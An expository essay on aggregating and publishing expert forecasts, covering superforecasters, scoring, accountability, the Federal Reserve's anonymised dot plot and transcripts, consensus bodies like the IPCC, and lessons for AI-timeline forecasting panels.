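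An organiser who has forecasters' track records can give more weight to those who have been more accurate. *Distilling the wisdom of crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to prediction markets or prediction polls. In the markets, people traded contracts that paid out if an event happened, and the price was treated as the group's probability. In the polls, people stated their probabilities and the organisers combined them. The market was more accurate than a simple average of the poll forecasts. However, polls of people working in teams were more accurate than the market when the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records and adjusted the combined forecast for calibration.

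A more drastic option is to keep only the best forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues tested this in the tournament's last season. They compared 139 superforecasters in team polls with 430 other people in team polls, and 122 superforecasters in a market with 404 other people in a market. The table shows the average Brier scores of the combined forecasts on 136 questions. The tournament's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so they are roughly double what they would be on the 0-to-1 scale.

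| How the forecasts were combined | Superforecasters | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Team polls, simple average | 0.166 | 0.228 |
| Team polls, weighted and extremized | 0.156 | 0.203 |
| Market price | 0.173 | 0.215 |

The choice of people mattered more than the rule for combining their forecasts. A simple average of the superforecasters' answers beat the best combination of the other group's, even though the other group was three times as large and its most accurate member was given about 16 times the weight of its median member. In the polls, the two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the superforecasters scored better because they were better at telling which events would happen. Teamwork may explain part of their advantage in the polls, but not in the market, where everyone traded alone.

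Rankings were less stable in the markets than in the polls, with a correlation of 0.20 between seasons. One large bet can determine a trader's ranking for the season, so luck may matter more in the markets. Even so, the best traders did as well as the best poll forecasters once both had joined superforecaster teams.

A selected group can be much smaller than this. Mannes and colleagues ranked people by their past accuracy and averaged the forecasts of the top three to six. They tested the method on about 31,700 estimates from laboratory studies and 28,000 forecasts from the Philadelphia survey, and didn't need the economists' names to do so. The small groups consistently beat the person with the best record so far, and were at least as accurate as the whole panel. Averaging several people reduces the damage if one of them has merely been lucky, like Sohn. *The Wisdom of Smaller, Smarter Crowds*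 also found that past performance in fantasy soccer could be used to pick smaller groups in advance that beat the larger crowd.

Publishing forecasters' names with their track records may encourage readers to follow the best forecaster instead of the average forecast. Mannes and colleagues told 96 adults about five forecasters whose typical errors in predicting a film audience were 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 people. When asked how large the error would be if they averaged all five forecasts, 67 said 30, the mean of the five errors. This answer ignores the fact that errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Someone who overlooks this has little reason to choose the average over the best forecaster.

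*Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* weights people by how much they contribute to the group's performance, since the most accurate people may share errors. Among 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 events, this worked better than equal weights or weights based on individual accuracy. An organiser needs each person's record on the same questions to calculate such weights, but does not need to publish it.

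### How many resolved questions are enough

Suppose Ben, the forecaster from the earlier example, answers a long series of independent yes-no questions. He says 80% or 20% each time, and the outcome he considers more likely happens 80% of the time. Finn always agrees with Ben about which outcome is more likely, but says 70% or 30%.

When the likelier outcome happens, Ben scores 0.04 and Finn scores 0.09, so Ben is ahead by 0.05. When it doesn't, Ben scores 0.64 and Finn scores 0.49, so Ben is behind by 0.15. Ben's expected advantage per question is

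0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.01

The standard deviation of this advantage is 0.08 on a single question, so the standard error of the average after *n* questions is 0.08/√*n*. For the expected advantage to be twice the standard error, the number of questions has to be

(2 × 0.08 ÷ 0.01)² = 256

Even with 256 questions, Ben's measured advantage over Finn would be less than two standard errors about half the time. Finn, the worse forecaster, would have the better score about 22% of the time after 25 questions and about 9% after 100. Telling Ben from Ana, who says 50% every time, takes only about 28 questions by the same calculation.

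The Good Judgment Project could collect this much evidence fairly quickly. Atanasov and colleagues report that between 85 and 147 questions resolved in each nine-month season, and half the questions lasted 82 days or less. The project would have needed two or three seasons to distinguish Ben from Finn.

Long-range AI timelines do not provide such a record, because the date of a single event would settle every question about AGI by 2028, 2029, 2030 and so on. Questions about benchmarks, company revenue and chip production resolve sooner, but one surprise, such as a new way to train AI systems, could affect many of the answers. If Ben's advantages on any two questions had a correlation of just 0.1, 256 questions would be worth only

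256 ÷ (1 + 255 × 0.1)

independent ones, or fewer than ten. The XPT's 38 resolved questions would be too few to separate forecasters as similar as Ben and Finn even if they were all independent. A good record on next year's benchmarks would also be limited evidence of good judgement about 2050, because nobody yet knows how well the first predicts the second.

AI systems can build track records faster than people can, because they can answer hundreds of questions at once. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, compares them with superforecasters on questions from prediction websites and on questions generated from data such as share prices. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that several systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. However, the institute last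 collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, and it warns that its statistical method for comparing them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time. On questions from prediction websites, a system from the company Cassi AI and one from an anonymous team both ranked above the superforecasters' median. Readers can therefore see an AI system's record without knowing who built it. Several systems with good records may still not provide independent opinions, because they could share errors if their developers use the same commercial models or similar training data.

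### Answering for results or for reasoning

Scoring people makes them accountable for their forecasts, even if only the organiser knows who they are. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions, "but it's not always good". Beck notes that accountability sometimes leads people to adopt the views of whoever will judge them.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) distinguish outcome accountability, in which people answer for their results, from process accountability, in which they answer for how they reached a judgement. Most researchers have preferred process accountability because they worry that people who fear blame for a bad result will think less flexibly or persist with a failing plan. Much of their evidence comes from short laboratory tasks whose right answers the researchers already knew.

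The Good Judgment Project compared the two kinds of accountability over its last season, with 1,850 participants and 137 questions. It scored one group on accuracy, another on quality of reasoning and a third on both. Trained forecasters outside the experiment rated the explanations without seeing participants' names or probabilities. The reasoning score combined these ratings with signs of effort, such as how often a participant updated a forecast.

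| What participants answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast (0 to 2) | Readings of an explanation that led the reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Reasoning | 0.33 | 10.6% |

The group scored on accuracy made the best pooled forecasts, and its lead over the group scored on reasoning grew during the season. The difference between the two groups' individual forecasts was smaller and depended on how the researchers measured error. Participants scored on reasoning wrote more persuasive explanations, but when readers changed their forecasts, 85% of the changes were improvements, and this share was about the same for both groups of writers.

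Another group, whose members were not accountable for anything, scored 0.41. They also received no feedback on their forecasts, so their poor score does not show the effect of accountability alone.

The tournament gave outcome accountability a good chance to work, because participants scored on accuracy received new scores about three times a month. Someone who forecasts AGI in 2050 cannot get such frequent feedback on that forecast. An organiser could still ask forecasters to justify their long-range answers and score them on questions that resolve soon. This would most resemble how the tournament treated the group scored on both justifications and accuracy, whose members were individually about as accurate as those scored on accuracy alone.

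### Between naming and anonymity

An organiser who can't wait for a record to build up can create a small one with test questions. The best-known method is the "classical model" of the mathematician Roger Cooke. Experts estimate the quantities of real interest, along with some whose true values the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, they typically give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value with a 5% chance of being too low.

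If experts are calibrated, about 90% of the true values on the test questions should lie between their low and high values, with half of those on each side of their middle value. Cooke's method gives more weight to experts whose results fit this pattern and whose ranges are narrow, and it can give no weight to experts whose calibration is poor enough. Studies that use the method commonly list the experts' names without showing who gave which answer, but the analyst keeps a record of who gave which answer so that reviewers can check the work.

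This arrangement would let readers of an AI survey see how many panelists work for AI companies, without making any panelist defend a number in public. The scoring would be harder to adapt. Test questions could cover forthcoming benchmark results or chip sales, but scores on a handful of questions would depend heavily on luck, and people who do well on them may not be good at forecasting AGI. Organisers can also publish names after a delay, as the US Federal Reserve does with its policymakers' projections.

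Each participant could also decide whether to publish their name. People who agree may differ from those who refuse in confidence, employer or opinions. Mayland, for example, discussed his forecasts under his own name, but he also co-authored LEAP's research, so he is hardly a typical respondent.

Suppose 40 of 100 researchers expect AGI by 2035. If 20 of those 40 agree to publish their names but only 10 of the other 60 do, two thirds of the named researchers expect AGI by 2035, compared with 40% of the whole group. A reader who sees only the named forecasts will overestimate how common this view is in the group. An organiser who has everyone's answers can prevent this by publishing the results for both the named researchers and the whole group.

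Participants should also have to decide, before the outcome is known, whether to be named. If they could wait, those who turned out to be right would be more willing to claim their forecasts, and named forecasters would appear more accurate than they were. Even when participants choose in advance, a gap between named and unnamed answers does not show that naming changed anyone's forecast.

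## How the Federal Reserve publishes its members' projections

The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) publishes its policymakers' projections on the day they finish meeting but withholds their names for about ten years. The projections come from the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. At full strength it has 19 participants: seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks. All 19 join the discussion and submit projections, but only 12 vote at any one meeting.

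### From 19 submissions to one chart

Participants submit projections four times a year. According to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026), in June 2026 they gave the outcomes they thought most likely for growth, unemployment and inflation in each year from 2026 to 2028 and in the longer run. They also gave the interest rate they considered appropriate, and said how uncertain they were and in which direction they thought their projections were more likely to be wrong.

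For each economic variable, the Fed then publishes the median, the full range, and a "central tendency" that leaves out the three highest and three lowest answers. For interest rates it also publishes the dot plot, a chart with one unnamed dot per participant for each year. The Fed began publishing ranges twice a year in 1979, after Congress required it to report on its plans. It moved to quarterly projections in 2007, added the dot plot in 2012, and started publishing medians in 2015.

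Each participant's projections assume that the Fed will follow the policy that participant thinks is right. Suppose two participants agree that inflation will be 3% next year if the interest rate stays at 3.5%, and 2.5% if the Fed raises the rate to 4.5%. The first would keep the rate at 3.5% to protect jobs, and so submits an inflation projection of 3%. The second would raise it, and so submits 2.5%. A reader would conclude that they disagree about the outlook for inflation, when they disagree only about where to set the rate.

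Each participant submits the rate they would choose, even if they expect the committee to choose a different one, so a dot is not a prediction of what the committee will decide.

### A median that nobody holds

In June 2026, the Fed's target range for its interest rate was 3.50–3.75%. Kevin Warsh, who had become chairman in May, submitted no projections, so the dot plot had 18 dots. Saphir (2026), in *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path ‘dot,’ launches communications review*, reports how many participants favoured each course by the end of the year:

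| Appropriate rate at the end of 2026 | Participants |
|---|---|
| Below the current range | 1 |
| In the current range | 8 |
| One quarter-point increase | 3 |
| More than one quarter-point increase | 6 |

Each dot marks the middle of a target range, so the eight participants who wanted no change appear at 3.625% and the three who wanted one increase appear at 3.875%. The median of the 18 dots is 3.75%, which no participant chose, because it is halfway between the ninth dot (3.625%) and the tenth (3.875%).

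Warsh's dot would have moved the median up or down, even with the views of the other 18 people unchanged. If he had favoured a hold or a cut, the median would have been 3.625%, and readers could have concluded that the committee leaned towards no change. If he had favoured an increase, the median would have been 3.875%.

Another problem arises because the Fed summarises each variable separately. As Saphir notes, policymakers themselves concede that the dot plot does not show how each person's forecasts of inflation and the labour market affect their view of interest rates. Imagine two committees of three people:

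| Participant | Inflation projection | Appropriate rate, committee A | Appropriate rate, committee B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5% | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Second | 3.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| Third | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.5% |

On committee A, people who expect more inflation want higher interest rates. On committee B, the person who wants the highest rate expects the lowest inflation, perhaps because they think the high rate will bring inflation down. The two committees would publish identical medians, ranges and dots. An investor who wants to know how policymakers would respond to unexpectedly high inflation needs to know which committee this is, but can't tell from the published figures.

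The medians also may not match any one participant's projections. If the three participants instead chose interest rates of 4.0%, 4.5% and 3.5%, the medians would still be 3% for inflation and 4% for the interest rate, but no participant would have projected both.

### The joint forecast of 2012

In 2012 the FOMC experimented with writing a forecast that the whole committee would endorse, which would at least be consistent. According to its October minutes, most participants thought their views of how the economy works differed too much for the committee to agree on a complete path for future policy soon enough. The task was especially hard because the Fed was then buying bonds as well as setting a short-term interest rate. The committee dropped the joint forecast and went back to looking for ways to improve the individual projections.

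The participants could not simply have averaged their numbers. A forecast of inflation in two years' time depends on the interest rates that the Fed sets in the meantime, so a joint forecast needs an agreed assumption about those rates. To agree on one, the participants would have had to negotiate several future decisions at once, before seeing the data on which those decisions should depend. Some other central banks agree on joint forecasts, but the FOMC has more participants than most of their committees, and its regional presidents have their own research staffs.

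The Fed's economists can avoid the negotiation because they can choose an assumption about interest rates without committing anyone to it. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed during the 2012 experiment, proposed in *Improving Fed Communications* (2025) that it publish a staff forecast along with alternative scenarios. At its June 2025 meeting, the committee had a preliminary discussion about using scenarios more widely and possibly changing the projections, according to its minutes (Federal Reserve, 2025).

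### When the names come out

The Fed releases the individual projections in two steps. After about five years, along with the meeting transcript, it publishes a table that groups each person's figures under a participant number, so readers can see which inflation forecast goes with which interest rate. After about ten years, it publishes a key that matches the numbers to names. If the Fed keeps to this timetable, readers will be able to see which of the June 2026 projections belong together in the early 2030s and learn who made them in the second half of that decade.

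The Fed does not at first publish the numbers that identify participants, so outsiders cannot follow a participant's record from one quarter to the next while that person is still setting policy. This makes the numbers less useful as pseudonyms than the codes in the Philadelphia survey of economists, but it lets participants change their minds without anyone accusing them of inconsistency.

Some members identify themselves anyway. In June 2016, James Bullard, then president of the St. Louis reserve bank, declined to give longer-run projections and published an explanation of his new approach. He also said he expected the appropriate interest rate to stay at about 0.63% for the whole forecast period. This let readers identify his dots on the dot plot, because nobody else had projected such a flat path.

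Researchers have used the delayed records to study questions that they could not answer from the dots. The economist Natsuki Arai, for example, has studied whether individual participants' projections fit together as standard macroeconomic theories suggest they should, which would not be possible with a table of unlinked medians. But by the time the records are released, many of the people who made the projections have left the committee, so it is too late for investors to use the records or for colleagues to learn whose judgement to trust.

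### The committee and its staff

Participants see the staff forecast before each meeting. They can accept it, or change it using what they know from business contacts, their own advisers or experience. Romer and Romer (2008), in *The FOMC versus the Staff*, tested whether the changes improved the forecast. They took the committee's published projections for 1979 to 2001 and asked how someone who had both forecasts should have combined them:

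outcome = *a* + *b* × staff forecast + *c* × committee forecast + error

Suppose the staff forecast inflation of 3% and the committee projects 3.4%. If the best values are *a* = 0, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.5, the best prediction is 3.2%. If they are *a* = 0, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, the best prediction is the staff's 3%, and the committee's figure gets no weight.

For inflation and unemployment, Romer and Romer found that *b* was close to 1 and *c* was close to 0, which means that the participants' departures from the staff forecast did not help on average. The results for growth were less clear-cut. A weight of zero does not mean that the committee forecast badly, because a committee that copied the staff forecast and added small random changes would get the same weight and be almost as accurate as the staff.

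The pooled judgement of a large, experienced group was therefore no more accurate than a forecast its members had already read. They had all started from the same document, so their errors were probably closely related.

Romer and Romer also found that differences between the participants' and the staff's forecasts helped predict interest rate changes that the staff forecast could not explain. The participants seem to have acted on their disagreements with the staff, even though these had not made their forecasts any better.

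Ellison and Sargent (2012) replied in *A Defence of the FOMC* that the comparison was unfair because the committee's projections describe outcomes it wants to guard against rather than those it expects. On their account, policymakers distrust their own model of the economy, so they choose a policy that will work tolerably well even if the model is wrong in a damaging way. For example, a participant might think inflation will probably be 2% but could plausibly reach 3%. She may set policy to cope with 3% and submit 3% as her projection. That projection will usually be too high, but it was never her best guess, so comparing it with the staff's best guess doesn't measure her forecasting skill. Ellison and Sargent showed that a model of this kind could reproduce all of Romer and Romer's findings.

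This defence conflicts with how the Fed describes the figures. The June 2026 minutes call them projections of the most likely outcomes. The comparison with the staff is fair if participants follow that description, because they are then not submitting worst cases. If they submit worst cases anyway, the public has been misreading the projections for years. Ellison and Sargent show that the committee's record is compatible with good judgement, but not that participants actually reasoned from worst cases.

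A simpler reason for caution is that the staff forecast assumes one path for interest rates, while participants each assume their own preferred path. These assumptions explain some of the difference between the forecasts, and a participant whose preferred policy lost the vote could miss the outcome without having misjudged the economy. Romer and Romer's data also end in 2001. The tests for bias that compared the staff with private economists likewise suggested that the staff worked carefully, but they didn't include the committee.

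### The dots and outside forecasters

Participants have an advantage over everyone else in forecasting interest rates because they set them. Engstrom (2026), in *Anchored to the Dot Plot*, finds that the Fed's projections were more accurate than several alternatives at many horizons. He also finds that people outside the Fed anchor on these projections, keeping their own expectations too close to the published figures. The paper is preliminary, and Engstrom is a Fed economist whom the June 2026 minutes list as a special adviser to the chairman.

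His two findings are compatible. Giving weight to a forecast with a good record makes sense, and an investor who ignored the dots would probably do worse. But the dots are wrong much of the time, and economists who rely on them too heavily will all repeat those errors.

In the worst recent miss, participants all made the same large error. In December 2021, all 18 put the appropriate interest rate at the end of 2022 at about 1.1% or less, but by then the Fed had raised its target range to 4.25–4.50%. Participants had expected inflation to fall to between 2% and 3.5%, and it turned out far higher. The narrow range of the dots did not reflect the risk of such a large error. The dots were conditional on an economic forecast that failed, and they were not wrong about what policy should be if inflation fell as expected.

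### Forecasts as arguments

A participant can influence a decision by voting, by speaking or by submitting a forecast that supports their position. Those who cannot vote have more reason to use the other two methods. Tillmann (2011) examined this in *Strategic forecasting on the FOMC*, using individual inflation forecasts from the 1990s that the Fed had released with names. He found that non-voting members who favoured tighter policy tended to forecast higher inflation than the consensus, and those who favoured looser policy tended to forecast lower inflation. He concluded that they used their forecasts to influence policy.

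Sincere forecasts should produce part of this pattern too, because anyone who expects high inflation will want higher interest rates, whether or not they vote. The evidence for strategy is that non-voters differ from voters, but that difference could have other causes. The governors always vote, so the non-voters are all regional presidents, who may have different information or be more independent of the staff forecast. Four votes rotate each year among 11 of the presidents, so a researcher can remove some of these differences by comparing the same president in voting and non-voting years.

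Rülke and Tillmann (2011), in *Do FOMC members herd?*, tested more directly for herding and exaggeration. They found neither in the members' forecasts of growth and unemployment, but the members' inflation forecasts showed strong signs of exaggeration, especially among non-voters. Overconfidence alone would be expected to affect all three forecasts, whereas the inflation forecast is the one that most directly supports a case for higher or lower interest rates.

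This kind of exaggeration may distort the published range more than the median. Suppose three participants expect inflation of 2.8%, 3.0% and 3.2%. If the lowest and highest each exaggerate by 0.3 points, they report 2.5% and 3.5%. The median is still 3.0%, but the range grows from 0.4 to 1.0 points. Exaggeration can still move the median if everyone with a motive to exaggerate wants the same policy.

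These forecasts predate the dot plot, which lets participants state the interest rate they prefer. Participants now have less need to argue for that rate through an inflation forecast, but they might exaggerate the rate instead. Non-voters have the same incentive as before, and their dots look the same as those of voters.

### Publishing what members say

The best evidence on how future publicity affects the committee comes from its discussions. Fed staff had long recorded FOMC meetings to help them write the minutes, and most members believed the staff erased the recordings afterwards. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed disclosed that it had kept transcripts, and soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. Researchers can therefore compare how members spoke before and after they learned that the public would read their words.

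Formal votes had never revealed much of the disagreement, apparently because members who objected in private often still voted with the chairman. Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, used the transcripts to estimate that members disagreed with the chairman's proposed interest rate about 30% of the time in discussion, but that only about 7.5% of their votes were dissents.

Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman once they knew about the transcripts. Publication therefore hid disagreement from the colleagues who most needed to hear it, because members could still vote against the chairman but by then it was too late to change their colleagues' minds.

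At about the same time, in February 1994, the Fed began to announce its interest-rate decisions on the day it made them and started a series of rapid rate increases. Anyone who simply compares meetings before and after 1993 could mistake the effects of these changes for effects of the transcripts.

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) reduced this problem in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* by comparing new members with experienced ones. New members are still building their reputations, so publicity should affect them more, while an unusual economic year should affect both groups similarly. The researchers measured what each member talked about at meetings under Alan Greenspan, chairman from 1987 to 2006, using an algorithm that sorts words into topics.

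They found that after 1993, new members covered a wider range of topics and referred to more data when reviewing the state of the economy, which suggests that publicity led them to prepare more thoroughly. But publicity also seems to have made them more conformist. When the committee discussed what it should do, new members stayed closer to Greenspan's choice of topics and engaged less in back-and-forth discussion.

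Hansen and colleagues then tried to judge which effect was larger by measuring how much the topics a member raised influenced what other members discussed later. New members became more influential, which suggests that the benefit of preparation outweighed the harm from conformity. This doesn't show that decisions improved, because a well-prepared speech can influence later discussion and still be wrong, and transcripts don't record doubts that members kept to themselves.

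The two studies are compatible, since members can give better speeches while raising fewer open objections. They also show that a five-year delay did not make members behave as if their words were private. It is unknown whether the ten-year delay in publishing the names attached to projections is long enough to do so, because no one has been able to observe the same participants submitting projections that would never carry their names.

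### Warsh's missing dot

Warsh told reporters in June 2026 that he had withheld his projections because of his long-held views about them, at least in their present form. According to American Banker's *Federal Open Market Committee meeting*, he objects that the projections are ineffective and may bind policymakers, who feel pressure to stick to them when conditions change. He had nonetheless encouraged his colleagues to submit theirs. He also announced a review of how the Fed communicates and said he would not be surprised to see a new system by the end of the year.

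The objection is plausible, since people may be reluctant to abandon a number they have published. But Warsh said that his colleagues submitted their figures in pencil, with big erasers, and did not feel bound by them six weeks ahead. In 2022 participants also showed that they can abandon their projections when they have to, delivering the equivalent of 17 quarter-point increases after foreseeing at most four. It is harder to know whether the earlier projections delayed the first increase. The German investors' article *Fed-Zinserhöhung am 9. Dezember* (2026) reports Warsh's similar view that signalling future rates kept the Fed on the wrong course for too long in 2021 and 2022.

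Anonymity should weaken the pressure he describes, because nobody can accuse a participant of abandoning a dot without knowing which one was theirs. But the chairman answers questions in public after each meeting, and reporters can ask him to defend the median even if he disagrees with it. Warsh kept his own view out of the median by not submitting a dot, but because he announced this, he became the only participant whose response to the questionnaire is publicly known.

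Readers could not have told which dot was his, so it would not have shown them what the most influential member of the committee wanted. His absence also removes one projection from the median, which mattered in June only because the others were evenly split. Former officials were more concerned about his general reluctance to discuss the outlook than about the missing dot. Kelty's *Silence by Trump's Fed chief risks rattling markets* summarises a *New York Times* report in which William English, a former head of the Fed's monetary affairs division, argued that communication matters more when policymakers vote less often. Donald Kohn, a former vice chair, said that markets cannot adjust in advance to worries the Fed never voices.

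In July, the Federal Reserve (2026) put three outsiders in charge of the communications review: Peter Fisher, a professor at the University of Washington; Arminio Fraga, a former president of Brazil's central bank; and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England. Sargent, who had defended the committee's forecasts against Romer and Romer, became co-leader of a separate review of inflation. The reviewers work independently but report to the FOMC. Zawya's *Fed's Warsh taps broad group of Fed outsiders to oversee review* notes that Warsh would probably need his colleagues' approval for the most important recommendations, so he may not be able to abolish the dot plot alone. The communications review also covers press conferences, meeting formats, minutes and transcripts, according to *Fed unter Warsh* (2026).

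Meanwhile, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a new set of projections after its September meeting. On 28 October, Warsh said he still did not plan to submit a dot. He also expected only some of the Fed's five task forces to finish by the end of the year, as Financial Express' *US Fed keeps rates unchanged* reports.

At the same press conference, he announced that one of the eight meetings in 2027 would deal only with long-term strategy, with no vote on interest rates expected. The Federal Reserve (2026) published the revised calendar on 12 November. 김 (2026) points out in a Korean news report, *미 연준, 2027년 금리 결정 7번만…10월 회의는 '전략 토론'*, that the calendar no longer has the asterisks that used to mark meetings with projections. The Fed may intend to drop or reschedule the projections, or it may only have wanted to avoid committing itself before the review ended. In early December, the reviewers'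 proposals were still outstanding and the Fed had not announced a decision on the dot plot.

### Applying the Fed's methods to AI

As a group, FOMC participants set the interest rate they project, so they can make a projection come true by voting for it, though events may force them to change the rate. Nobody can make AGI arrive in 2032 by voting for it, so Engstrom's finding that the Fed's projections compare well with the alternatives is weak evidence that insiders at AI companies can forecast AI progress better than outsiders can.

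A target that a company sets for its own work, such as OpenAI's goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, is the closest equivalent to a dot. The company decides how much money and computing power to spend on the goal, so the date partly expresses an intention. But its leaders cannot decide that the research will succeed, so the target is more like the participants' projections of growth and inflation, which the Fed influences but does not control. Romer and Romer found that the participants' inflation projections added nothing to the staff's forecasts.

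AI forecasters also face the problem of differing assumptions about policy. Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2035 if governments leave AI development alone, and a 20% chance if they slow it down. One thinks a slowdown has a 10% chance and the other thinks it has a 75% chance. Their overall forecasts are

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%

and

0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%

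The 26-point gap comes entirely from a disagreement about politics. An organiser who asked only for the overall forecast could not discover this. Asking for all three probabilities and publishing them together would show readers the source of the gap and which beliefs belong to the same person.

Linked answers would also make panelists easier to recognise. The Fed deals with this by waiting five years to link the figures. Readers of an AI panel's forecasts need to understand current disagreements in time for the decisions that depend on them, so the panel could publish linked answers in broad bands, such as "before 2035" and "above 10%", and release the exact figures later.

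A fixed delay before naming people would also treat AI forecasters unequally. Suppose a panel collects forecasts in 2026 and publishes the names in 2036. Someone who gave AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 would then be judged against a known outcome, while someone who gave it a 10% chance of arriving before 2050 would still be judged only on other people's opinions. FOMC participants don't have this problem, because nearly all their projections cover the next three years, so the outcomes are known long before the names are published.

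The transcript studies probably apply more directly, since they concern how people behave in discussion rather than what they forecast. An AI panel that announced it would publish its debates after five years could expect its members to prepare better and object openly less often. The drop in objections might be smaller in a panel without a powerful chair, because much of the conformity on the FOMC was towards Greenspan. It might also be larger, because an AI researcher who contradicts a prospective employer has more to lose than a Fed governor with a 14-year term.

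## Estimates issued in an institution's name

The FOMC gave up on a joint forecast because its participants could not agree on one soon enough. Many other organisations publish a single estimate in their own name, even when the people who produced it still disagree.

### From draft to signature

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its AI model Claude Opus 4.6 describes a typical procedure. Specialist teams tested the model for dangerous abilities and wrote a report, which a separate team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's policy on catastrophic risks, made the final decision. In other organisations, the members also negotiate the wording before anyone signs.

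Whoever writes the draft strongly influences the result. Suppose ten analysts privately give chances of between 5% and 60% that AI will be able to do most office work by 2032, and the drafter writes 20%. An analyst who believes 25% can accept that, but one who believes 60% has to argue for a complete rewrite. The group may then debate whether to publish 20% or 25%, and drop the 60% view although nobody has refuted it.

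A group that can't agree on a number may choose a phrase instead. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced it, later asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%. Anthropic's wording for Opus 4.6 is similarly open to interpretation. The company expected "with high probability" that models "in the near future could cross" its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. People who expected this within three months and people who expected it within three years could both have agreed to that sentence.

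The person who signs must also consider the institution's reputation. A blogger who wrongly gives a 30% chance of a disaster loses little, but a government body that does the same may face hostile headlines and questions about its budget, so it may prefer a reassuring figure that everyone else shares. A body whose job is to warn people has the opposite worry, because missing a disaster would embarrass it more than raising a false alarm.

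Concern for its reputation can also make an institution slow to revise its estimates. Suppose an institution has published a median date of 2040 for some AI milestone, and its analysts now think 2032 is right. To avoid an abrupt change, it closes half the gap each year and publishes 2036, then 2034, then 2033. Every revision is in the same direction even if the analysts learn nothing new, so an attentive reader can predict the next one. Readers couldn't predict revisions this way if each published date reflected everything the analysts knew.

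Despite these drawbacks, an institution can pay for models and data that few individuals could afford, and can maintain a forecast after its first authors have left. It may also have confidential information. Anthropic measures how much AI is speeding up its own research, which nobody outside the company can do directly. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) says the company publishes only some of the results, for competitive reasons. Private data can make an estimate more accurate but also harder to check.

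### What a climate consensus left out

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) negotiates its text more thoroughly than most institutions. Scientists write its long reports, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The 2007 summary gave a range of 18 to 59 centimetres for sea-level rise by the end of the century. Most of the rise came from seawater expanding as it warms, melting glaciers outside the polar regions and a gradual response of the ice sheets.

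The range left out the possibility that ice in Greenland and West Antarctica would begin to flow into the sea much faster, because the available models could not represent it. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the search for agreement often leads groups to leave out poorly understood processes such as this faster flow. In excerpts published by Grist, they point out that the new range was narrower than the IPCC's previous one and that its upper end was lower, although recent observations had shown that ice sheets could change quickly.

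An omission like this can leave the middle of a forecast almost unchanged while removing most of the danger. Suppose the models give an average rise of 40 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 59, and there is a separate 10% chance that fast-moving ice adds another 60 centimetres. Including the ice raises the average by only 6 centimetres. But the chance of a rise above 59 centimetres goes from 5% to about

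0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%

An AI timeline could omit early dates in the same way. If a committee cannot agree on how to model AI systems that speed up AI research, it may extrapolate from past trends and mention the potential speedup only in the text. The median might still be reasonable, but people planning for fast progress would be given too low a probability of it.

Solomon, Alley and colleagues replied in *A closer look at the IPCC report* in January 2008 that the criticism was misleading and that the summary did discuss the possible contribution from faster ice flow. Solomon had co-chaired the working group responsible for the summary. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that readers notice numbers and often ignore the qualifications around them. People were already quoting 59 centimetres as the maximum without mentioning what it left out.

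The two sides agreed that the summary included a warning but no number that reflected it. The search for consensus may not have been to blame, since a single author using the same models might have published the same range. But as Oppenheimer and colleagues noted, the IPCC could also have drawn on past observations or asked experts for their probabilities.

Oppenheimer and colleagues also described an earlier case, in which scientists from 1974 onwards projected the loss of ozone from the upper atmosphere. Their models mostly left out certain chemical reactions because researchers had discounted them years before. Some scientists worried about the omission, but assessments played it down until 1985, when researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole, which the missing reactions turned out to explain. Oppenheimer and colleagues recommended more short reports on particular dangers, perhaps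 by competing teams of experts, and full consensus reports no more than once a decade.

### Recording who disagrees

An institution can issue a single estimate and still disclose some objections to it. US intelligence agencies, for example, negotiate National Intelligence Estimates together, but an agency that rejects a judgement can attach its own view under its own name.

The estimate of October 2002 on Iraq concluded that Saddam Hussein's government was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau objected that the evidence was not compelling. The Department of Energy accepted the conclusion but thought that the aluminium tubes cited as important evidence were probably meant for something else. After the invasion, inspectors found no active programme.

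Because the dissenting agencies were named, readers could see who had objected, which a vote count would not have shown. The Department of Energy had the government's leading experts on the centrifuges that the tubes were supposedly for, so its objection on that point deserved more weight than a single vote. The public version of the estimate, released the same month, mentioned some disagreement about the tubes but did not name the agencies. The procedure also records disagreement only between agencies, so an analyst whose own agency overrules her cannot add a footnote.

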